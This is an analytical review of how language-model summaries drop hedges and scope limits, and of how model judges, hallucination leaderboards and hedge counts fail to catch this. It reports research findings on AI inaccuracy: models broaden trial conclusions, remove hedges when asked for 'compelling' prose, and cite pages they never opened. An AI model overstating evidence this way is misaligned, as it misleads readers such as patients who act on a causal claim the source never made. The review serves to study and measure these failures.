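One sentence can make several claims. Some checkers therefore use a language model to split the summary into short statements, check each one against the source, and report the share that the source supports. A sentence-level check gives a single label to LLaMA's sentence calling dulaglutide an "effective and safe treatment option". Splitting the sentence produces a separate statement that the drug is safe, so a reviewer can see that the source doesn't support that part.

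But splitting can also separate a claim from its qualification. A poor splitter could turn "the seller is liable if warned" into "the seller is liable" and "the seller received a warning". The source supports neither, so an accurate summary would fail the check. The splitting instructions should require each hedge, condition and scope limit to stay in the same statement as the finding it qualifies.

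A checker that splits the summary into pieces can't find omissions, however small the pieces are. To find what the summary left out, it has to split the source and look for each piece in the summary.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, and its instructions determine what counts as an error. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints the full instructions for one judge, which receives the source and one sentence from the summary and checks whether the source directly supports every factual claim in that sentence. Under these instructions, "The drug reduced pain" would pass even if the source qualified that finding.

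*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a stricter rubric that requires a summary to preserve the "epistemic strength" of the source's main claim. A judge that follows it should reject a change from "may reduce" to "reduces". The rubric also lets a summary omit peripheral details, including methodology. This is sensible for many documents, but a drug trial's methodology includes the dose, the length of the trial and who took part.

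Stricter rules can cause a check to reject more good summaries. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports several versions of a checklist for a judge of summarized conversations. One revision barred summaries from presenting one side of a speaker's mixed view as the whole view, which is close to what a reader of split court decisions would want. It also tightened two other checks. The share of good summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%, and because the changes were made together, it is hard to tell which of them caused the drop.

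Language models used as judges do not always beat simpler methods. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of hotel descriptions, entailment models and simple statistics matched human labels of faithfulness moderately well, while model judges were unreliable. The labels came from crowdworkers and were of poor quality, so the study is weak evidence against model judges in general.

#### Can a judge notice what is missing?

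The best evidence comes from medicine. Some doctors use software that drafts notes from consultation transcripts, and audits have found that omissions are the most common error in these notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether model judges could find such omissions. They corrected a set of notes against the transcripts, then paired the corrected notes with flawed copies containing one error each. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

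One study built eight judges that differed in what they checked, how they answered and how many times they ran. It measured how often each judge scored the flawed note lower than the good one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Asking the judge to look for omissions helped very little. Two judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on both faithfulness and completeness flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the perfect notes. Changing the wording, taking several votes and using a program to improve the prompt did not produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text to point at. People may not share this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted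 messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

All eight judges used the same GPT model and had to answer briefly, without reasoning first. Two of the designs, rerun on a Gemini model, scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The gap therefore isn't limited to one company's model, though newer models with more time to reason might narrow it.

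Making the judge work from a list of facts helped. One method had a model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check the note for each fact. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the good ones. A single prompt that told a model to follow the same steps and allowed it to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. A doctor who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten notes on which the first method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and agreed with the first method every time.

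This is the hand method from the previous section, in which the facts are listed first and then looked for. Even the better detector missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes. The missing facts were things like an allergy or an examination result, and none was a certainty rating or a dissent. But certainty ratings and dissents are also separate pieces of information that can be left out without making any other sentence false, so there is little reason to expect automatic judges to do better on them.

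Both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. A finding could be missing from the examination section, for example, but still be mentioned in the diagnosis. Both methods would probably also miss the problem in a summary that puts "some of the evidence was of low certainty" four paragraphs below the finding it qualifies. The judge should therefore have to quote a passage that connects the qualification to its finding.

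Human summaries can be unreliable references. Fox and colleagues also checked 98 notes by clinicians in two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Some notes stated a tentative judgment as fact. One doctor told a patient, "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. If that note were the reference, a model would get a higher ROUGE score for making the same mistake.

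### FaithBench and the current leaderboards

FaithBench, released in 2024, tested detectors on difficult summaries, chosen because popular detectors disagreed on them. The summaries came from ten language models in eight families. Human experts marked the unsupported passages and sorted them into three main categories. Unwanted passages contradict the source or add something with no basis in it. Benign passages add something that isn't in the source but follows from common knowledge or simple reasoning, so most readers would accept them. Questionable passages could count as either, depending on who judges them.

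Even the best detectors had an accuracy of nearly 50%, about as good as a coin toss on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. The test set left out the easy cases on which detectors agreed, so this figure does not mean that they were wrong half the time in ordinary use. The error categories matter more for whether summaries keep qualifications. An expert could mark "reduces" as unwanted where the summary should have said "may reduce", but could not mark a missing certainty rating because the categories apply only to text that appears in the summary.

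The current leaderboards have the same limit. Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, has each model summarize a private set of articles and runs its own detector, HHEM, on the results. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination (a statement the source does not support). According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a third-party listing, the set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and the last update was in May 2026. The listing includes each model's hallucination rate, factual consistency, share of articles summarized, and summary length.

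None of the four columns measures lost qualifications. A model that copied the first sentence of every article would have a very low hallucination rate. Its summaries would be unusually short in the length column, but a long summary can also omit a certainty rating.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a newer Vectara leaderboard, which covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from data. The leaderboard uses FaithJudge, a model judge given examples of hallucinations marked by people. The examples make it better at finding unsupported statements, but it still checks only for those.

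FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind (2024), comes closer to measuring coverage. Models answer requests about a long document, and three judge models from different companies grade each response. The judges first decide whether the response adequately addresses the request, then whether the document supports everything in it. An empty but accurate response fails the first test. A summary that reports a finding but omits how certain it is could still pass both, because it does what the user asked and the document supports every sentence. A second version of the benchmark has improved judges, but it still measures whether a response is grounded in the document.

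A high rank on any of these leaderboards is a reason to expect few invented claims from a model, but it is very weak evidence of whether the model will report that a ruling was 5 to 4.

### False holdings in legal briefs

A summary can also state a false limit, which gives a checker a specific statement to examine. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI systems could find false statements about court decisions. They had counted more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They also gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no steady improvement. About 25% of citations were false with early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

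Their test set has 1,300 entries. A thousand are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before such lawyers were likely to be using language models. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 entries are statements of a case's main holding that language models wrote for an earlier study. The researchers checked all of these by hand, and only 42 were right. The whole set contains 1,107 errors of five types:

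- 158 citations to cases that do not exist
- 189 citations with the name of a different case
- 177 wrong page numbers
- 167 quotations with a word or two changed
- 416 false statements of what a case held

To make a holding false, the researchers instructed the language model Qwen3-32B to remove any limiting language, which makes the holding broader, or to insert a limit if there was none, which makes it narrower. One brief contained the sentence "These rules cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge." The model broadened it by changing "These rules" to "any private policies", but also narrowed it by adding "under Kansas law".

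The same instructions gave the model seven ways to change a holding, only one of which was to widen or narrow its scope. Others included reversing the burden of proof, turning a duty into an option, and assigning the rule to the wrong stage of a case. A second legal expert reviewed 40 of the altered holdings and agreed with 95% of the labels.

The researchers tested five language models as agents. Each could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, including searches of the web and of CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They also tested Claude Code, a commercial agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives each system's recall, the percentage of the errors it found.

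| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 58 |
| Wrong case name | 100 | 84 | 100 | 97 | 84 | 49 |
| Wrong page number | 53 | 4 | 19 | 51 | 26 | 19 |
| Altered quotation | 95 | 72 | 79 | 64 | 43 | 31 |
| False holding | 83 | 66 | 60 | 49 | 51 | 46 |

Liu and colleagues' figures show that five of the six systems did worse on page numbers, which free databases often lack, than on false holdings. The figures therefore don't quite support their conclusion that false holdings are the hardest errors to detect. But false holdings are still the errors that matter for qualifications. The best system missed about one in six of them, and three others missed around half.

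GPT-5's 83% recall is a rough guide to how well it finds false accounts of a ruling, but it doesn't measure how well it finds lost limits. The figure covers all 416 false holdings together, so it doesn't show whether removed limits are harder to spot than inserted ones. Most of the false holdings did not come from the rewriting step. If 258 of the 300 statements by language models were false, only about 158 of the false holdings were rewrites, and some of those changed something other than scope.

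High recall also came with many false alarms. As an agent with search tools, GPT-5 found 84% of all errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Without the tools, it found 58% of the errors. Claude Code found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error. Errors are rarer in real filings, so a larger share of the flags would be false there.

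Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. More than a third of the errors GPT-5 missed were ones it had not finished checking when it ran out of steps. Checking summaries is easier because the team already has the source and can give the judge model the whole opinion.

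### Counting hedge words

Counting hedges seems like a quick way to check whether a summary keeps its source's qualifications. A program counts words such as "may", "suggests" and "possibly" in both texts and divides each count by the number of words in that text. If the rate is lower in the summary, the summary is presumably worded more confidently than the source.

Checks that count hedging words miss errors in which a summary moves a hedge from one finding to another. Suppose a source reads "The drug may reduce pain. It reduces nausea," and the summary reads "The drug reduces pain. It may reduce nausea." Each text has one "may", so the counts match even though the summary misstates both findings. Counting hedges is also harder in legal texts, where "may" often grants a power rather than expressing doubt, as in "the court may dismiss the case".

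*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, the study of Japanese medical videos described earlier, shows how misleading the totals can be. It used a language model to summarize the transcripts of 74 long videos, then counted hedges from two lists. The formal list included "it is considered that", "not necessarily" and "in some cases", and the conversational list included "kind of", "I wonder" and "I feel that".

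The combined rate of both kinds of hedge fell from roughly 50 per 1,000 words in the transcripts to 14 in the summaries, even though formal hedges became more common. In a separate count using a standard dictionary, words of certainty and words of tentativeness both became rarer. Whether the summaries appear less hedged, more hedged, or just plainer therefore depends on the word list.

The rise in formal hedges did not make the summaries safer. The researchers had labeled 64 of the videos as false or misleading and potentially harmful to viewers' health. A language model identified 63 of them from the full transcripts but only 32 from the summaries. The researchers suggest that summarizing made the misleading videos sound more coherent and authoritative, partly because institutional and technical terms became more common. They can't separate this effect from the loss of other content, and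 with only ten accurate videos in the sample, the figures could easily change in a larger study. Still, someone who looked only at formal hedges would have concluded that the summaries were more careful than the videos.

Other programs measure how confident a sentence sounds as a whole. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) trained a small model to convert a sentence's wording into a confidence score. The small model's scores were closer to people's average ratings than large language models' scores were, and it runs on an ordinary local machine at almost no cost. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) had language models rate how decisive each sentence sounds, from 0 to 1, and found that their ratings correlated with people's.

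Either method would improve on a count if it scored the same finding in the source and in the summary. A higher confidence score in the summary would then point to a particular lost hedge. This comparison would not help with lost scope limits, because "the drug reduced pain in adults over sixty" and "the drug reduced pain" are expressed with equal confidence.

### How model judges grade hedged text

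An automatic judge that penalizes hedges could do more harm than one that ignores them, because it would rank a summary that keeps "may" below one that drops it. Several tests have found this penalty, though none used summaries.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers to factual questions and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which do not change whether an answer is right. Five judge models then marked the answers against a key. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge marked as correct.

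| Judge | Plain answer | Answer with added doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 |

GPT-4-turbo was the exception, rating answers that expressed doubt slightly more favorably. The doubt made little difference to human judges, who in a smaller test on 100 answers were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with those expressing doubt.

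The effect could also reverse a comparison between models. Llama-3-70B chose a stronger GPT model's answers over a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. The rate fell to 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers.

These judges are old, but later studies found similar results with other kinds of text. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models graded answers to job interview questions. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, and every model tested scored the confident ones higher. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had three models review 504 research papers in versions with more or less confident wording. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores all three gave, but so did adding words that stress certainty to the hedged versions, so scores did not simply rise with confidence.

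The evidence is mixed. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, described earlier, AI reviewers preferred the papers that kept their unsupported qualifications. Length may explain this preference, or judges may like a paper to discuss its limitations but dislike a text full of "perhaps".

These tests differ from the grading of summaries in whose doubt is being expressed. "I'm not sure, but" expresses the answerer's doubt, which a grader with an answer key can ignore, whereas "may" in a summary reports the source's doubt, and dropping it is an error. A judge that marks down hesitant answers might still treat "may" correctly in a summary if it can see the source.

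Before relying on an automatic judge, a team can test whether it detects dropped hedges. The team can take sources whose main finding is hedged and write two summaries of each, identical except that only one keeps the hedge. The judge should choose the hedged summary every time. The team should then repeat the test with sources that state their finding firmly, where the judge should choose the summary without a hedge, because a judge that always chooses the hedged summary would pass the first test. Each pair needs to go to the judge in both orders, since some judges favor whichever summary comes first.

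## Testing summaries of a single scientific study

Automatic checks are poor at detecting missing qualifications, so the main evidence on summaries of single studies comes from human readers. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models, and two experts in text analysis and science communication judged how broad the conclusions were.

Of these summaries, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts and 600 were of 100 full articles. The abstracts came from eight journals, four medical (such as *The Lancet*) and four multidisciplinary (such as *Nature*). The researchers took the 25 most recent from each, working back from December 2023. The full articles were clinical studies from the same four medical journals.

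The researchers tried three prompts on the abstracts, though not on every model. The simple prompt was just a request for a summary. The systematic prompt included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved models' answers in earlier research. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

The experts classified the conclusion of every original and every summary as broad or restricted. A conclusion was broad if the text stated at least one result as a generic, in the present tense or as a recommendation, and restricted otherwise. As a check, a third researcher classified 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, so people can apply these rules consistently.

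### Results by model

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. The table shows how six newer models, tested in March 2025, summarized those 100 abstracts when given the simple prompt.

| Model | Summaries with broad conclusions | Newly broadened | Narrowed | Newly broadened, as a share of the 80 restricted abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 | 89% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 | 60% |
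| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 | 36% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 | 18% |

ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 restricted conclusions and narrowed 3 broad ones, so its summaries had 45 more broad conclusions than the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee report the 48 as 48%, a share of all 100 abstracts. But 20 of those abstracts were already broad, and the coding could not show whether the model broadened them further. The model broadened 48 of the other 80, or 60%.

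Among the four older models, LLaMA 2 70B produced 51 broad summaries of the same abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo produced 50, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 34, and Claude 2 produced 19.

Nearly all the broadening occurred in summaries of the medical abstracts. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 had broad conclusions. Subtracting the medical abstracts leaves 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals, so only 12 of those could be broadened. The same subtraction gives 91 broad summaries of these abstracts by GPT-4 Turbo, 88 by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 86 by Claude 2 and 83 by LLaMA 2. Claude 2 and LLaMA 2 therefore produced slightly fewer broad conclusions than the original abstracts contained. The newer models summarized only the medical abstracts, so the study is weak evidence about summaries of physics or psychology.

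#### What an odds ratio of 9 means

The paper describes ChatGPT-4o's summaries as 9 times more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions, and LLaMA 3.3's as 39 times. That can't be literally true, since 9 times 20% is 180%. The figures are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- abstracts: 20/80 = 0.25
- ChatGPT-4o's summaries: 65/35 = 1.86
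- odds ratio: 1.86/0.25 = 7.4

The published figure is 9 rather than 7.4 because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the prompt, the settings and the repeated use of the same abstracts. Broad conclusions appeared in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 20 of the abstracts, so they were 3.25 times as frequent in the summaries. An odds ratio is close to this ratio only when the event is rare in both groups.

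#### Did Claude overgeneralize?

Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, and they suggest using Claude to summarize science. They count ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that did differ, though it produced only one more broad summary than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (41 versus 40). The p-values were 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on either side of the usual cutoff of 0.05. Neither was below 0.025, the paper's own cutoff for this analysis after correcting for multiple tests.

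Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed 2. If the two directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about 4 times in 100,000, which suggests the change is real. Claude broadened fewer conclusions than most of the other models, but a reader who relied on its summaries would still have seen twice as many broad conclusions as a reader of the abstracts.

### Prompts and temperature

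Asking for accuracy made most models worse. The table gives the number of broad summaries of the 100 medical abstracts under each prompt.

| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with a drop from 31 to 24 that could be due to chance. The systematic prompt had no significant effect overall.

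Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to being told not to think of a pink elephant, but they say this explanation is untested. A simpler possibility is that the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies without mentioning scope, so the model may not have treated dropping an age limit or a past tense as an inaccuracy. The results are a good reason not to rely on "be accurate", but they don't show that a prompt listing the populations, doses and time periods to keep would also fail. Max Rollwage of the mental health AI company Limbic similarly said in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that a deeper look at prompts might have improved or clarified the results.

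In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) changed the input instead. They gave six models eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology and, in some prompts, repeated one or two sentences of the abstract at the end. Summaries from those prompts shared more words with the abstracts, whether the repeated sentences were key or random. The study did not measure whether the summaries kept qualifications. Someone could adapt the method to do so by repeating the sentence that states a trial's limits and checking whether the summary keeps more of those limits.

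Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, made a larger difference. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at temperature 0, where the output varies least. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half of the summaries at 0.7 were broad, about 19% would be broad at 0. Many chat websites don't let users change the temperature, so lowering it is mostly an option for people whose software sends requests directly to a model through a programming interface.

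### The comparison with expert summaries

*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of medical research, written by experts for clinicians. It had covered all 100 of the full articles, so the researchers could compare its summaries with 600 written by models. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Like ChatGPT-4o's 9, this figure compares odds, not how often broad conclusions appeared. If 30% of the expert summaries had broad conclusions, for example, 68% of the models' summaries would have them, a little over twice the share.

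The figure of 4.85 is also an average over models that behaved very differently. The paper's regression results imply these odds ratios against the expert summaries:

| Model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, programming interface | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, three separate runs | 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 29 |

Half of the 600 summaries came from ChatGPT-4. Someone choosing a model would learn more from the separate figures.

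News coverage of the study left out some of these qualifications. Live Science reported that chatbots were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries", but the comparison with experts used only 600 of those. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt, and it measures how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were wrong.

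The comparison shows that a short summary of a trial need not be broader than the trial report, since the expert summaries in *Journal Watch* did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they had broad conclusions. Some of the gap between the models and the experts could still be house style, if the editors of *Journal Watch* prefer the past tense. The comparison also doesn't show that models exaggerate more than people in general. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that *Journal Watch* writers are specialists writing for other specialists, and that press officers, who have reasons to hype research, might do worse.

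### Is a change of tense an error?

House style matters because the study's totals are, in practice, counts of changes in tense. For the four older models, the number of newly broadened conclusions equals the number of shifts from past to present tense in every case. GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, for instance, has 41 of each. Under the study's definitions, a generic is always in the present tense, and so is nearly any recommendation ("should be considered"), so a text can hardly have a broad conclusion without a result in the present tense. The paper gives no such breakdown for the newer models, but the study used the same definitions for them.

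Some of these changes are harmless. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. Few readers would act differently because of the change.

In a more serious example, a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". This turns a correlation into a cause, and a woman might reasonably change her habits because of it. Peters and Chin-Yee classify both examples as shifts from past to present tense.

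One of their recommendations, that developers silently add an instruction to report results in the past tense, would make this weakness worse. Almost any model would then score better, but "dulaglutide was effective and safe in youths" omits the dose and the 26 weeks just as the present-tense version does. A team that uses this method should record changes of tense separately from omitted populations, doses and time limits.

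#### Were the broader claims justified?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Matt Grawitch argues that the study measures changes in wording and cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts are among the most cautious and compressed parts of a paper. In the discussion section, authors are supposed to interpret their results, and they often generalize much further than the models did. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, so he thinks the study may have counted normal summarizing as overgeneralization.

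Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated much of this, and they argue that whenever a user asks only for a summary, it should be judged against the original text. Peters told Live Science that generalization can seem "benign, or even helpful" until one realizes that it has changed the meaning of the research.

Their standard is safer for anyone who will act on a single trial. The researchers who ran the trial know its weaknesses and may have left out a recommendation on purpose, and a reader of the summary can't tell whether a broad claim came from them or from the model. Grawitch is right, though, that the 60% rate doesn't show how many of the broadened claims were false.

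Answering that question means comparing claims with the evidence in the paper. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a way to do this for claims in abstracts and introductions. A program retrieves the passages of the paper relevant to a claim, scores how far the claim's wording goes beyond them, and gives a short reason. Applied to summaries, such a score could distinguish the coffee sentence from the diabetes one, and could also identify a summary that faithfully repeats an exaggerated abstract.

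### Are newer models worse?

Peters said in a press statement carried by Healthcare in Europe that newer models such as ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had, "worryingly", "performed worse than older ones", but the evidence for this is mixed. This is partly because the researchers did not access all the models in the same way. They used LLaMA 2 and Claude 2 through a programming interface, at a temperature of 0.7. To capture what ordinary users get, they used every newer model except LLaMA 3.3 through its chat website, where the company sets the temperature and may add hidden instructions.

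The interface may affect how broad a summary's conclusions are. GPT-4 Turbo powered ChatGPT-4 when the researchers began collecting data. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized the full articles through the programming interface, the odds of a broad conclusion were 2.8 times those of the articles themselves. In three runs through the ChatGPT website, the odds were 4.8, 4.5 and 9.0 times those of the articles. The statistical analysis found no significant difference between summaries from the websites and summaries generated at a temperature of 0.7, but when the researchers used a model only on a website, the analysis can't easily separate the website's effect from the model's.

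Two comparisons avoid the problem, and both support Peters. LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.3 both ran through a programming interface at a temperature of 0.7, and the number of broad summaries rose from 51 to 89. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o both ran on the website, and the odds ratio compared with the full articles was between 4.5 and 9.0 for ChatGPT-4 and 24 for ChatGPT-4o. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, produced 41 broad summaries of the medical abstracts, compared with 65 for ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is the cause, and note that ChatGPT-4.5 was still a preview. Two model families got worse between particular versions, which is too little evidence to establish a trend and weak support for their suggestion that people consider using older models.

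#### Tests of models from 2026

Newer models have replaced all ten. Nobody appears to have published a systematic repeat of the experiment with models from 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. He calls this an anecdotal check, and one article is too few to show that the problem is gone.

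*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a larger recent test, in which seven AI systems wrote research reports on questions that require finding and combining many documents. For each main claim in a report, one program gathered evidence for the claim from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model judge then scored the claim from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers count a claim scored 3 or higher as materially misleading. The table gives the share of such claims on the largest of the four question sets.

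| System | Claims scored 3 or higher |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

Current models therefore still overstate evidence, at least in this kind of work. The ranking also differs from the one in 2025, when Claude models overstated findings the least. Combining sources is a different task from summarizing one study, so we can't tell from these figures which model would best preserve the limits of a single trial. The figures are still a good reason not to choose a model based on its maker's 2025 results.

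Some of the overstatement may come from not reading the sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that working with the full documents can reduce the problem.

### Abstracts compared with full text

Many summaries of a study summarize only its abstract, because publishers often keep the full text behind a paywall and abstracts are short and easy to collect. *Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a newsletter for hospital doctors in which a language model summarizes the abstracts of new trials from five leading journals.

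A model can't keep a qualification that is missing from the text it was given. Suppose a full article contains 14 qualifications of its main finding, its abstract contains 9 of them, and a summary of the abstract keeps 6. The summary keeps 67% of the abstract's qualifications (6/9) and 43% of the article's (6/14). Of the eight missing qualifications, the model dropped three, and the other five were never in the abstract. The first score is fairer to the model, and the second shows what share of the study's qualifications reaches the reader. A test should report both if readers will think they are getting a summary of the whole study.

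Abstracts may also sound more certain than their papers. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave full articles from eight journals to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The model identified each article's main result, then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. About 14,000 articles had all three ratings.

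In the six journals (in fields such as health care, electronics and agronomy) outside the humanities and social sciences, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The abstract rated highest in some journals and the conclusion in others. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were rated about equally.

Thelwall concludes that a model relying on abstracts may pass on too much certainty. His experiment supports part of that argument, that the sections read differently to one model, but it didn't test any summaries. The model also saw the whole article when it rated the abstract, so the ratings don't show how the abstract would read alone. No people checked the ratings. Thelwall considers a check unnecessary because he was asking how a model interprets the text, but without one we don't know whether a human reader would notice the difference.

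The choice of passage can affect how well a model identifies a trial's result. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* tested three GPT models on classifying 250 cancer trials as positive or negative. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.89 when given only the abstract's conclusions, and 0.94 when given the methods and results as well. The best model, GPT-o1, rose from 0.93 to 0.98. The conclusions alone were evidently not always a reliable guide to a trial's result. The test covered classification, not summarization, and a model that correctly labels a trial as negative might still summarize it poorly.

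Giving the model a whole article doesn't solve the problem. In the experiments by Peters and Chin-Yee, the odds ratio for ChatGPT-4o was 9 when its summaries were compared with abstracts and 24 when they were compared with full articles. For DeepSeek, the ratios were about 3 and 41. The abstracts and articles came from different studies and the prompts differed slightly, so the length of the input may not explain the increase. But these figures provide no evidence that a model given the discussion section will use it to limit its claims.

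### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

Abstracts in at least one field have become less hedged since language models came into wide use. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compares 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The combined rate of ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" stayed level, at 9.29 before and 9.25 after.

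The average abstract in the collection has 177 words, so hedging fell from an already low rate of about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

Jang and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with AI-assisted writing that removes caution. If researchers had simply become bolder, they argue, assertive words should have become more common too. An experiment in *Paper Pilot* (2026) shows that models can do this. Two models received cautious paragraphs, along with the data behind them, and had to make the paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions overstated the evidence, for example by removing hedges or adding superlatives. Even with rules meant to tie the text to the data, one model removed hedges 29 times and the other 11 times. But the paragraphs were made up for the test, and asking for "compelling" prose encourages stronger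 claims, so an author who asks only for better grammar might keep more hedges.

The conference data can't establish that AI caused the fall in hedging. The researchers knew only whether a paper came before or after ChatGPT, not which authors had used a language model. Bolder authors might also delete "may" without adding "prove". Hedging fell at both conferences that had papers from both periods (by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR), so a changing mix of conferences doesn't explain the fall, but the researchers did not adjust for changes in topic or paper length. Hedging was also already declining in some places before ChatGPT. Thelwall cites a count of hedges in 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* that found a decline between 1997 and 2021.

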